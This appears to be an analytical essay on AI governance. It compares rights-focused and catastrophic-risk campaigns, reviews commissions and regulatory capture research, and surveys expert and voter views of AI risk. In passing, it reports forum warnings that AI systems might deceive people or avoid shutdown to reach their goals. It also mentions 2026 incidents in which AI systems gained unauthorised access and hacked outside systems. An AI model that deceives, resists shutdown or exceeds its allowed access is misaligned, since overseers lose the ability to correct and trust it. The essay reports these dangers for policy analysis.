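The method appeals to people in both camps. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposed a citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, to decide how fast frontier AI should advance. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* argues that giving more people a say beforehand is the remedy both for AI escaping human control and for governments losing their sovereignty. The essay also concedes the main practical objection, that a proper global process would take years and there may not be enough time.

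Some events with "people's" in their names work differently. The People's AI Assembly, which AI Now and the media group More Perfect Union held in New York in October 2026, was a public meeting with famous speakers, including the writers Naomi Klein and Arundhati Roy.

### The forum in the US Capitol

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which atomic scientists founded in 1945, held a forum on advanced AI in the US Capitol on September 18, 2025. Its partner, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), paid for the event. About 80 people came from government, national security institutions, universities, industry and civil society. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not who said it. The organisers named only two members of Congress, the Democrats Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, and a few institutions, including the RAND Corporation, so outsiders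 can't check how many participants came from AI companies.

The Federation of American Scientists published its account of the meeting, *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks*, in January 2026. Its opening page describes a different event, a June roundtable on AI and biology, apparently because the staff reused a page from another report in the series.

Participants traced loss of control to what makes AI useful, which is that a company can give a system a goal and let it work for a long time with little supervision. If the system goes wrong, it may keep misbehaving in ways that are hard to notice or interrupt, rather than make one visible mistake. Several speakers warned that a system might deceive people or avoid being shut down if that helped it reach its goal. The danger grows when the system runs on computers that outsiders can't inspect.

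The participants were sceptical of a "Manhattan Project for AI", which the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission had recommended the year before. They thought competition between companies drove the race more than governments did, and that China cared more about spreading AI through its economy than about reaching general AI first. Like Kak, they distrusted rivalry with China as a guide to policy, but they did so because they feared it would lead to miscalculation and war.

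The FAS drew up six policy options after the meeting:

- define advanced AI by what it can do, such as automating research, instead of by test scores
- give the government its own ability to test models and set safety standards
- run war games on misuse, loss of control and escalation
- set up trusted channels through which companies can report incidents
- create a coordination centre modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center
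- work more closely with allies, especially those that supply AI hardware

Nobody at the forum formally endorsed these options. Most concern what the government should learn and plan for, and only the safety standards might bind companies.

### Grades for the nine risks

The grades for *Artificial Power* are based on its executive summary and its discussion of general AI. A risk missing from those passages may appear elsewhere in the report, so one entry is ungraded.

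| Risk | People's AI Action Plan | *Artificial Power* | Capitol forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Mentioned | Discussed | Absent |
| Privacy and surveillance | Mentioned | Discussed | Absent |
| Jobs and working conditions | Recommended on | Discussed | Mentioned |
| Concentration of power | Discussed | Recommended on | Mentioned |
| Environmental harm | Discussed | Mentioned | Absent |
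| Misuse for cyberattacks or weapons | Absent | Mentioned | Recommended on |
| Military accident and escalation | Absent | Not graded | Recommended on |
| Loss of control | Absent | Mentioned | Recommended on |
| Falling behind a rival country | Mentioned | Discussed | Discussed |

The two camps leave out each other's subjects. The coalition's statement contains nothing on AI systems that escape human control, and the forum's report doesn't cover discrimination or the environment at all. The report mentions work only in passing, for example in a remark that the workforce may need to adapt.

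Some of these gaps mean less than others. The coalition's statement uses the word "privacy" only in the name of a member, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). EPIC still cares about privacy, so a short text that 90 groups can sign is a poor guide to what each of them cares about. The forum's organisers confined it to national security and global risk, so it is not surprising that it left out hiring software. The energy that advanced AI consumes would have fitted more easily, as part of the discussion of supply chains.

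AI Now treats loss of control as a claim to resist. *AI's False Gods* (2025), a chapter of the report, argues that fears of existential risk have done as much as anything to speed the industry along, because they make AI look supremely capable. AI Now also works on safety in a narrower sense, with published research on the security risks of weak AI safety frameworks and on the loosening of nuclear regulation to power data centres. When AI systems gained unauthorised access in 2026, one of its scientists blamed the companies for neglecting standard cybersecurity. On this view, a model that escapes its limits is evidence that the company was careless, and the remedy is ordinary safety engineering.

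### Does talk of extinction serve the companies?

Many in the rights camp go further and argue that extinction talk benefits AI companies. They have made this argument since at least the 2023 British AI summit. In The Citizens' *AI Summit Press Release* (2023), Cori Crider of the legal group Foxglove objected that the government had ignored monopoly and cited a coroner's finding that toxic Instagram posts had contributed to a teenager's suicide.

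AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that investigates automated decisions, has published a fuller version of this argument. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compared AI companies with cigarette makers. In December 1953, tobacco executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer the evidence on smoking by calling for more research. Other industries copied them. He argued that AI executives do the reverse by advertising an enormous future harm, which makes bias and deepfakes look minor and suggests that only the companies can control what they have made.

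His evidence comes mainly from 2023. That March, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, which none of them observed. In May the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter on the risk of extinction from AI. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, repeated its wording and then praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Kayser-Bril doubts that anyone planned this in secret and thinks it more likely that executives saw how well the story worked and kept telling it.

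Others have made similar arguments. The scholarly paper *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) describes the existential-risk thesis as an ideological distraction from surveillance and concentrated computing power. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, blames the industry for the existential-risk story. In *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, Goodman (2026) interviewed the computer scientist Timnit Gebru two days after Trump and six companies signed the White House safety accord. Gebru called the companies' position "a ploy for regulatory capture" and wanted courts to hold them liable under existing law.

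Parts of Kayser-Bril's history are wrong. He writes that official documents, such as American ones from 2016, never listed societal collapse among AI's risks. The White House's main report on AI that October described superintelligent machines that escape human control and might cause extinction, though the report concluded that such fears should have little effect on current policy. The EU expert group's 2018 draft also covered loss of control, and Thomas Metzinger, who pressed for that passage, was not an industry ally. Kayser-Bril also writes that von der Leyen pushed to water down the AI Act "a few months" after her speech. Lawmakers kept the rules on high-risk systems when they agreed on the act that December, and the Commission proposed delaying those rules almost two years later.

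His claim about attention has better support. The EU's code of practice, the proposed omnibus and the White House accord all put frontier dangers ahead of everyday harms such as discrimination. This fits the theory that future dangers have displaced present ones, but does not show that companies arranged the shift. Officials may have found it easier to regulate a handful of developers than every employer who buys software.

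The claim about motive is harder to test. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, California's first frontier AI bill, which was about catastrophic risk. Their opposition seems to count against the claim, because a company that wanted lawmakers to concentrate on catastrophe should have welcomed the bill. A defender could reply that the companies favour discussion of catastrophic risk but oppose laws about it. But if support and opposition both count as evidence for the claim, we can't use the companies' behaviour to test it.

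The danger could also be real even if the people warning about it had a selfish motive. California's working group used the same tobacco history to argue that companies may know more about their products' dangers than they admit. By 2026 OpenAI's models had hacked outside systems, so people who worried about control could point to incidents as well as executives' speeches.

### Whether the same rules would serve both

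The usual reply to the distraction argument is that the two camps need many of the same rules. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* makes this case from the left, arguing that AI could cause many catastrophes whether or not extinction is likely, and that private companies shouldn't have so much power over the outcome. An article in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, warned against dismissing superintelligence as science fiction while companies pursue it as a business plan.

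The two camps' texts overlap on some kinds of rule. Both want people outside the companies to examine AI systems. A briefing paper for the Capitol forum listed liability for harm, outside testing and incident reporting as options, and rights groups have asked for similar duties for sellers of hiring software.

But even where the camps agree on a type of rule, they disagree about its scope. SB 53 requires companies to report critical safety incidents, which don't include biased decisions about job applicants. Bias audits of hiring software wouldn't detect a model that evades its developers. The camps may also want reporting to serve different purposes. The forum's participants suggested a secure channel where companies could report problems without fear of unclear or punitive responses. Gebru and others in the rights camp want companies to face legal consequences. Companies might report more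 problems through a confidential channel, but a public one would help victims sue.

The best test of the reply is the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which FLI organised. In January 2026 FLI brought about 90 people to a New Orleans hotel without telling them who else was coming, according to Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), a repost of an article from the technology site The Verge. The guests included union officials, church leaders and conservative academics. The participant list in Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) includes staff of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), EPIC, the AFL-CIO union federation's technology institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on loss of control. Colin McGlynn, of the progressive group Demand Progress, wrote in his entry that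 the tensions between AI ethics and AI safety hurt both sides.

The coalition published 33 principles on March 4. Hardin (2026), in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, listed endorsers from Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, to the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. Forty-two organisations appear on the declaration's website, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), and five of them had also joined the People's AI Action Plan: the American Federation of Teachers, Public Citizen, Ekō, the Economic Security Project and the Tech Oversight Project. The ACLU and EPIC went to the meeting but are not among the 42.

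The draft FLI prepared for the meeting shows how much the camps could agree on. It would prohibit superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. It also opposes AI monopolies, gives people rights over their personal data, and proposes criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. Several principles protect children, but no principle deals with discrimination or the environment.

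The need for support from both Bannon and unions may explain those two gaps, since both subjects divide American conservatives from progressives. Child safety fared best here, as it did in Congress's negotiations over state laws. Joint campaigns can cover more when the partners are closer politically. For example, a declaration by The Elders, a group of former world leaders, names biological, chemical and nuclear risks and also condemns mass surveillance and discrimination.

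Some people who focus on catastrophic risk have their own reasons to widen the agenda. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on a forum where many of them write, cites polling in which 89% of British people wanted an independent AI regulator with real powers. On this evidence, far fewer people need convincing about regulation than about extinction. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* likewise suggests that the field may need a broader base to achieve its goals.

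### What each camp won in law

Rights groups can point to the EU AI Act's duty to assess effects on fundamental rights. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no such duty. In November 2021, EDRi and more than 100 other organisations asked lawmakers to add one, and Parliament included it in its version of the bill. The final act requires public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance to assess the risks to people's rights before they start using a high-risk system. Most private employers are exempt. The groups publicly asked for the duty before it was added, which is good evidence of their influence, although academics and members of Parliament were asking for the same thing.

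The duties on general-purpose models in the same act are the clearest success of the catastrophic-risk groups. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, FLI told the Commission that the proposal should cover these models. The evidence that FLI influenced the early debate is stronger than the evidence that it influenced the final text, because ChatGPT later gave lawmakers their own reasons to act.

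Groups focused on catastrophic risk and groups focused on corporate power campaigned jointly for SB 53. In California, a bill's sponsors are outside groups that propose it and often help draft it. One of SB 53's three sponsors, the Secure AI Project, works on catastrophic risk. Another, Economic Security California Action, campaigns on corporate power and the cost of living. Its sister organisation signed the People's AI Action Plan, and Teri Olle, who leads the California work, contributed to *Artificial Power* and went to New Orleans. SEIU endorsed the plan and supported the bill.

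Among the partners, catastrophic-risk groups won binding duties on developers, while the economic campaigners and the unions got little beyond the plan for CalCompute.

Neither camp has a comparable federal statute on AI companies. The *AI Accountability Agenda* from Senator Markey's office opens its proposals with a section on giving power back to workers, which is close to the rights groups' framing, but the agenda is not binding.

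### Who gets into the room

Rights groups have had regular chances to testify. Kak appeared before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in May 2025 to oppose the ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate voted down six weeks later. Another AI Now researcher testified to New York's city council in October 2026. Catastrophic-risk specialists have had similar chances. Yoshua Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, who both endorsed the Pro-Human declaration, testified to a Senate subcommittee in July 2023.

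Who has influence on official bodies depends on the subject. Consumer and digital rights groups had seats on Colorado's task force, which dealt with discrimination, and a few on the EU's expert group. Specialists in catastrophic risk had more influence over rules for frontier models, since Bengio chaired a group that wrote part of the EU's code and also reviewed California's report. In July 2024, more than 30 European organisations sent the AI Office recommendations for the AI Act's advisory forum. A year later, EDRi and its allies wrote that the office had not acted on them.

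Hardin reports that FLI also has more than 35 full-time staff and an advertising campaign of up to $8 million in five states. In March 2026 Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, told state agencies to work with FLI on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions. This is FLI's closest partnership with a state government, and it concerns harm that chatbots are already doing to families.

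Left-wing politicians have engaged with both camps. In April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders brought American and Chinese AI experts to the Capitol to discuss uncontrolled AI. At the People's AI Assembly that October, New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, backed a major expansion of the state's moratorium on data centres.

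## Does industry membership explain the omissions?

Companies held seats on four of the main commissions: the US Chamber of Commerce's, the Atlantic Council's, the National Security Commission on AI and the EU's expert group. Each of the four gave at least two of the nine risks no more than a mention. Company members may have kept inconvenient subjects out, but the gaps could also come from a narrow mandate, the report's date, the need for every member to agree, or politicians' beliefs about what worries voters.

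| Explanation | What should follow if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Industry interest | Commissions with more company members neglect the risks whose remedies would cost those companies money | Commissions without company members neglect the same risks |
| Narrow mandate | The gaps match what the convenor left out of its instructions | Commissions with broad instructions leave gaps too, or commissions with narrow ones go beyond them |
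| Date and evidence | A risk enters reports once there is good evidence for it | Early reports cover a risk and later ones neglect it |
| Consensus | Disputed subjects disappear between the draft and the final text | Subjects that nobody disputed also go missing |
| Voter concern | Commissions and lawmakers act on the risks that worry voters | They act on risks that voters rank low |

### Company seats and missing risks

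A simple count goes against the industry explanation.

| Body | Seats held by company staff | Risks recommended on | Risks absent or only mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Council commission | 14 of 21 | 5 | 2 |
| EU expert group | 23 of the final 50 (the group began with 52) | 6 | 3 |
| US Chamber of Commerce commission | 5 of 12 | 5 | 3 |
| National Security Commission on AI | At least 4 of 15 | 6 | 3 |
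| California working group | None | 2 | 6 |
| People's AI Action Plan | No AI companies | 1 | 6 |

The bodies without company members omitted the most risks, and the body with the largest share of company seats omitted the fewest. But California's group had a narrow subject and the People's AI Action Plan is very short, so the counts reflect scope and length at least as much as willingness to raise a risk. They don't show that executives broaden a commission's interests.

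None of the four commissions with company members proposed to limit the market power of the largest AI companies. The National Security Commission came closest, with its proposal for public research computing. We would expect this lack of proposed limits if industry membership explained the omissions. But California's group, which had no company members, also did no more than mention market power, so a commission can neglect the subject without them.

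Companies had a clearer effect on what happened to a risk after a commission took it up. Industry members of the EU's group threatened to leave over "non-negotiable" limits, and the group kept the four subjects under a milder name. In California, legislators removed compulsory audits from SB 53 after the working group finished. Companies could argue against audits in the legislature without a seat on the group, so membership is only one route to influence and may not be the most important.

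### How researchers identify capture

Regulatory capture is harder to prove than influence. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and that industry influence produced through some identifiable mechanism. A good policy is therefore not capture, even if companies lobbied for it. The oldest theory of capture concerns established companies that want strict rules to keep out new competitors, but this definition also covers companies that want weak rules or none.

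*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists three conditions that make capture more likely in AI: rapid innovation, companies that know much more than their regulators, and resources concentrated in a few hands.

Wei and colleagues identified 15 ways companies influence policy and asked experts which ones mattered in American AI policy. They held 17 interviews in early 2024 with people from government, research and civil society, none of whom then worked for a company that built general-purpose models. Agenda-setting, in which companies stress some problems and play down others until officials adopt the same priorities, came up in 15 interviews, more than any other mechanism. One researcher thought the focus on AI-generated text and images had drawn attention away from the use of AI by police and armies. Interviewees also pointed to direct advocacy (13 interviews), influence over academic research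 (10) and control of information (9).

Agenda-setting is the mechanism most relevant to commissions, since a commission's main product is a list of priorities. But Wei and colleagues do not include a seat on an advisory body among the 15 mechanisms. They mention industry's over-representation on such bodies only in a footnote, as something that could make capture easier.

The interviews show how informed people think influence works, but they don't measure how many policies it changed. Most interviewees did not believe that American AI policy was already captured. They named 14 different goals for regulation, which makes the public-interest half of the definition hard to apply. Someone who cares most about innovation and someone who cares most about fairness could disagree about whether the public lost anything when a commission left out a recommendation.

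Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, instead counted reported instances of capture in the news. They listed 27 mechanisms, including lobbying, hiring former officials, ignoring existing law and "hyping technologies", and looked for them in 100 articles. Twenty-five came from a collection the researchers shared among themselves. The other 75 were Reuters reports on AI regulation published around international AI summits and the EU's negotiations between 2023 and 2025.

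Two members of the team read each article separately and recorded the mechanisms they saw in it. They chose exactly the same ones for 21 articles, agreed on at least one for another 44, and had none in common for the remaining 35. They then discussed their disagreements and dropped any label that either reader still thought the evidence didn't support. This left 249 instances of mechanisms, and 11 articles had none.

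They also recorded the arguments that people in the articles used to justify the industry's conduct. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15). The third was national interest, including the fear of "falling behind". Several American commissions gave this fear as the reason for their work. Industry influence may have produced that framing, but officials could also have come to fear China's progress on their own.

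Each of the 249 instances is a reported tactic, whether or not it changed policy, and Birhane and colleagues make no claim about causes. Their list includes companies publicly complaining about unfair rules, and governments repeating industry arguments, even if officials had reached the same view on their own. By Wei and colleagues' definition, most of the instances would be evidence of attempted influence at best. The results also depend heavily on the choice of articles, since lobbying appeared in 40% of the researchers' own collection but only 3% of the Reuters sample. The two readers often disagreed at first, so another team using the same list could well arrive at a different total.

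### Does industry play catastrophe down or up?

Critics accuse AI companies of both playing down risk and playing it up. Wei and colleagues' interviewees described executives who dismiss outside experts as out of date and say that engineers who really understand AI are not afraid of it. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) found nearly the opposite in 75 public safety documents from three companies that make chatbots. These documents present risk as "expansive and urgent", requiring constant monitoring, testing and gradual release, most of which the companies would do themselves. The documents leave it unclear who would hold the companies to account.

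Both accusations can be true because companies have different interests. A developer of frontier models may benefit if lawmakers believe only experienced developers can manage the danger. A venture capital firm invested in dozens of start-ups would be hurt by the licensing rules that might follow. A bank that buys software to assess loans has little reason to discuss catastrophe.

The same company may also speak differently to different audiences. According to Wei and colleagues, many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. De and colleagues cite the 2023 testimony of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who urged Congress to regulate AI while saying that the benefits of the company's existing tools "vastly outweigh the risks." The two statements are consistent if the danger lies in future models, but they also suit a company that would rather see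 rules for products it has not yet released than for its existing ones.

The evidence does not support the claim that frontier developers always exaggerate catastrophic risk, or the claim that they always play it down. The Atlantic Council's commission included members from Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic, but it did no more than mention loss of control, and Anthropic supported SB 53. Companies may instead do whichever suits them. To test this, a researcher would have to predict in advance what each company will say to different audiences, for example that a company will write more about catastrophe in its own safety documents than in comments on a bill that would bind it.

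Company members may also neglect a risk because it is not part of their work. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched the technical documents of seven families of AI models from 2022 to 2025. The companies covered discrimination from the beginning and paid more attention to cyberattacks and weapons in the last two years, but they rarely covered addiction to chatbots or the loss of skills. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that companies concentrate on risks that the law already covers, that affect customers' trust, or that are easy to detect. They describe this list as largely their own perception, but it fits the Chamber's commission, whose report is strongest on the subjects its company members handled at work. People who never deal with electricity supply or competition law at work could leave both out of a report without meaning to protect anyone.

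### Mandates, dates and unanimous reports

Narrow mandates explain more of the gaps than anything else. They explain why the National Security Commission ignored private employers' hiring software, why California's group left out jobs and data centres, and why state committees on government software did not discuss AI systems with goals of their own. They do not explain why the Chamber's commissioners left out environmental harm, because their instructions were broad. A narrow mandate also did not always limit what a group covered. Texas asked its council to examine government software, and the council recommended risk assessments for private companies as well.

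The mandate is also not a fully separate explanation from industry interest, because industry interest can shape the mandate. A business federation set the terms for one of the two business commissions, and a think tank that had received donations from several members' employers set them for the other. A company that can influence the instructions has less need to influence the members. A narrow mandate therefore explains why the commissioners left a risk out, but not why the convenor excluded it from the mandate.

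A report's date matters most for how it treats loss of control. The National Security Commission warned of it briefly in 2021, and by 2025 California's group and the EU's code of practice were proposing remedies. Two reports don't fit this pattern. The EU expert group's draft of December 2018 explained how a self-improving system might drift away from human values, and the Atlantic Council's commission barely mentioned the risk in 2026, when the evidence was much stronger. Dates don't explain the omission of older problems. The EU's group had already covered AI's energy use when the Chamber's commission left it out, and the evidence of biased software that existed when the Chamber's commission reported still existed when the Atlantic Council's did.

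The need for consensus best explains omissions where there is a record of disagreement. The EU's group shortened disputed passages between the draft and the final text, and Colorado's task force made no substantive recommendations where its members firmly disagreed. But the need for consensus can't explain the omission of a subject that nobody opposed including, and nothing in the Chamber's report suggests that its members argued about electricity. The need to agree also doesn't always make a report bland. The National Security Commission voted unanimously for a report that opposed a ban on autonomous weapons.

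A consensus rule gives each faction a veto, so it can increase companies' power even if they did not propose it. If commissions decided by majority and published dissents, outsiders could see who had objected to what.

### What voters worry about

Politicians may prefer to act on harms that voters already recognise. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which warnings about AI would move Americans to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They surveyed 1,063 people on October 20 and 21, 2025, and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 vote. They tested 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

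Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Forcing a choice avoids a common problem with ratings, where people often call everything important. Jobs did best and children came next, with very consistent scores across the three messages. Existential risk did worst overall and came last or second to last in most groups, though 18-to-24-year-olds ranked it fourth of the six.

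The method only compares the themes with one another, so a theme can come last and still worry people. The same paper cites polls in which around 60% of the public was concerned about losing control of AI. Three messages are a small sample of the ways to describe a risk, and one badly received line about an AI therapist pulled down the mental health score. The test did not include bias or energy use, so it can't explain why commissions left those out. It also came before the AI safety failures of 2026, which may have made loss of control seem less remote.

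Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public on AI risk, including extinction, and hope that rules against everyday harms will also help prevent catastrophes. They therefore had no obvious motive to make existential risk look unpersuasive.

The results fit what happened in Congress, where successive proposals to override state AI laws exempted child safety. They partly fit the Atlantic Council commission's report, which cited polls and then made recommendations on jobs and energy bills but proposed nothing for children. California, the EU and the White House all acted on catastrophic risk, although it was the hardest danger to persuade people about in the test. Politicians evidently also respond to other things, such as incidents and specialists' advice.

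Public opinion may matter less for AI than for other subjects. In a separate survey of about 10,000 people in five countries in June 2025, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. Research that Trippenbach and colleagues cite suggests that officials and organised interests mostly decide policy when the public pays little attention to a subject. If so, weak voter concern and industry interest are compatible explanations, because weak concern gives industry more room to influence policy.

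### Do the missing risks matter?

A commission can reasonably leave out a trivial risk, so it helps to know which risks specialists consider serious. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi survey of 272 experts from 37 countries on this question. Hung and colleagues took their sector ratings from the same survey. Between its anonymous rounds, the organisers showed participants the spread of answers and the reasons behind them, so that they could revise their own. Anonymity makes it harder for famous or confident members to sway the others, and repeating the questions clears up disagreements that come from misreading them.

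The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. The experts assessed the 24 risk categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, each rating only the ones they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each risk. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy.

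Assuming governments and companies took no further action on AI risks, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. The average estimate was 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities, 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, 18% for concentration of power and about 17% for AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones. When the experts instead assumed that everyone made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power.

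The Chamber's commission made no recommendation on three of those five. Two of the three, environmental harm and concentration of power, are also among the risks that federal documents cover least. The omissions therefore matter if the experts were even roughly right.

That is a large proviso, because specialists in a danger tend to rate it higher than other people do, and many of the panel had volunteered. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Estimates for 2030 from forecasting tournaments were between 0.01% and 0.35%, though for a far worse catastrophe, on the scale of 800 million deaths. The definition of catastrophe also combines very different harms. AI could cause $100 billion in environmental or economic losses worldwide without coming close to killing a million people.

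These figures can't support precise probabilities or a strict ranking, since the average severity scores of the top five risks differed by only 0.05 on a five-point scale. But even if every estimate were ten times too high, the experts would still be giving several risks that commissions barely discussed about a 1% or 2% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's own summary, notes that most risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance as "intolerable".

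The chance of catastrophe is a poor measure of some harms. Biased hiring software can wrong many people one at a time without causing a disaster, so a low chance of catastrophe would not justify leaving it out.

The experts also judged that AI's users and the general public were the most exposed to its risks, while governments and developers of general-purpose models were the most responsible for reducing them. This is a good reason to include companies on commissions, since they will have to do much of the work, and an equally good reason to include the people at risk, who had few seats on most of these bodies.

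### Why the cases cannot settle the question

With so few commissions and five possible explanations, almost every omission fits more than one explanation. The Atlantic Council could have left out biased software because of its company members, its mandate or its need for agreement. Studying more commissions would help only if these features varied independently, and they don't, because the convenor usually chooses both the subject and the members. A business federation that wants advice on competitiveness will write that into the mandate and appoint people who care about it. Even a strong link between company membership and missing risks would therefore not show that one caused the other.

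Companies also choose whether to take part, and those that accept may differ from those that refuse. A body with no company members can still hear company witnesses or include academics with start-ups, as California's did. Counting company members therefore understates industry's involvement by an unknown amount.

An experiment could separate the explanations. Researchers would recruit the kind of people who join commissions, from companies, universities, unions and campaign groups, and assign them to panels at random. Every panel would get the same mandate, evidence and deadline. Company staff would hold two-thirds of the seats on half the panels and none on the rest. In each group, some panels would have to reach consensus, and others would vote and publish dissents. People who did not know a panel's make-up would then grade its report on each risk.

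Such an experiment would have to be large. If 60% of panels without company staff and 30% of panels with them recommended action on market power, researchers would need about 40 panels of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With ten members per panel, that would be 800 people. Volunteers on a mock commission also have less at stake than an executive whose company will have to obey the resulting law.

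State committees would be more realistic to study, because there are more of them to compare. A legislature could draw some members by lot from a list of qualified nominees, which would make the number of company members partly random. Researchers could then follow each risk from the mandate through the testimony and drafts to the final report. If a risk came up in testimony and disappeared after company members objected, that would be evidence that industry interest explains the omission. If the risk was never in the mandate, the convenor would be the person to ask why it was left out. At least two people should grade each text separately and publish how often their grades matched before they discussed them, as Birhane and colleagues did.

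This kind of tracing also depends on convenors publishing the drafts, which the Atlantic Council did not do.
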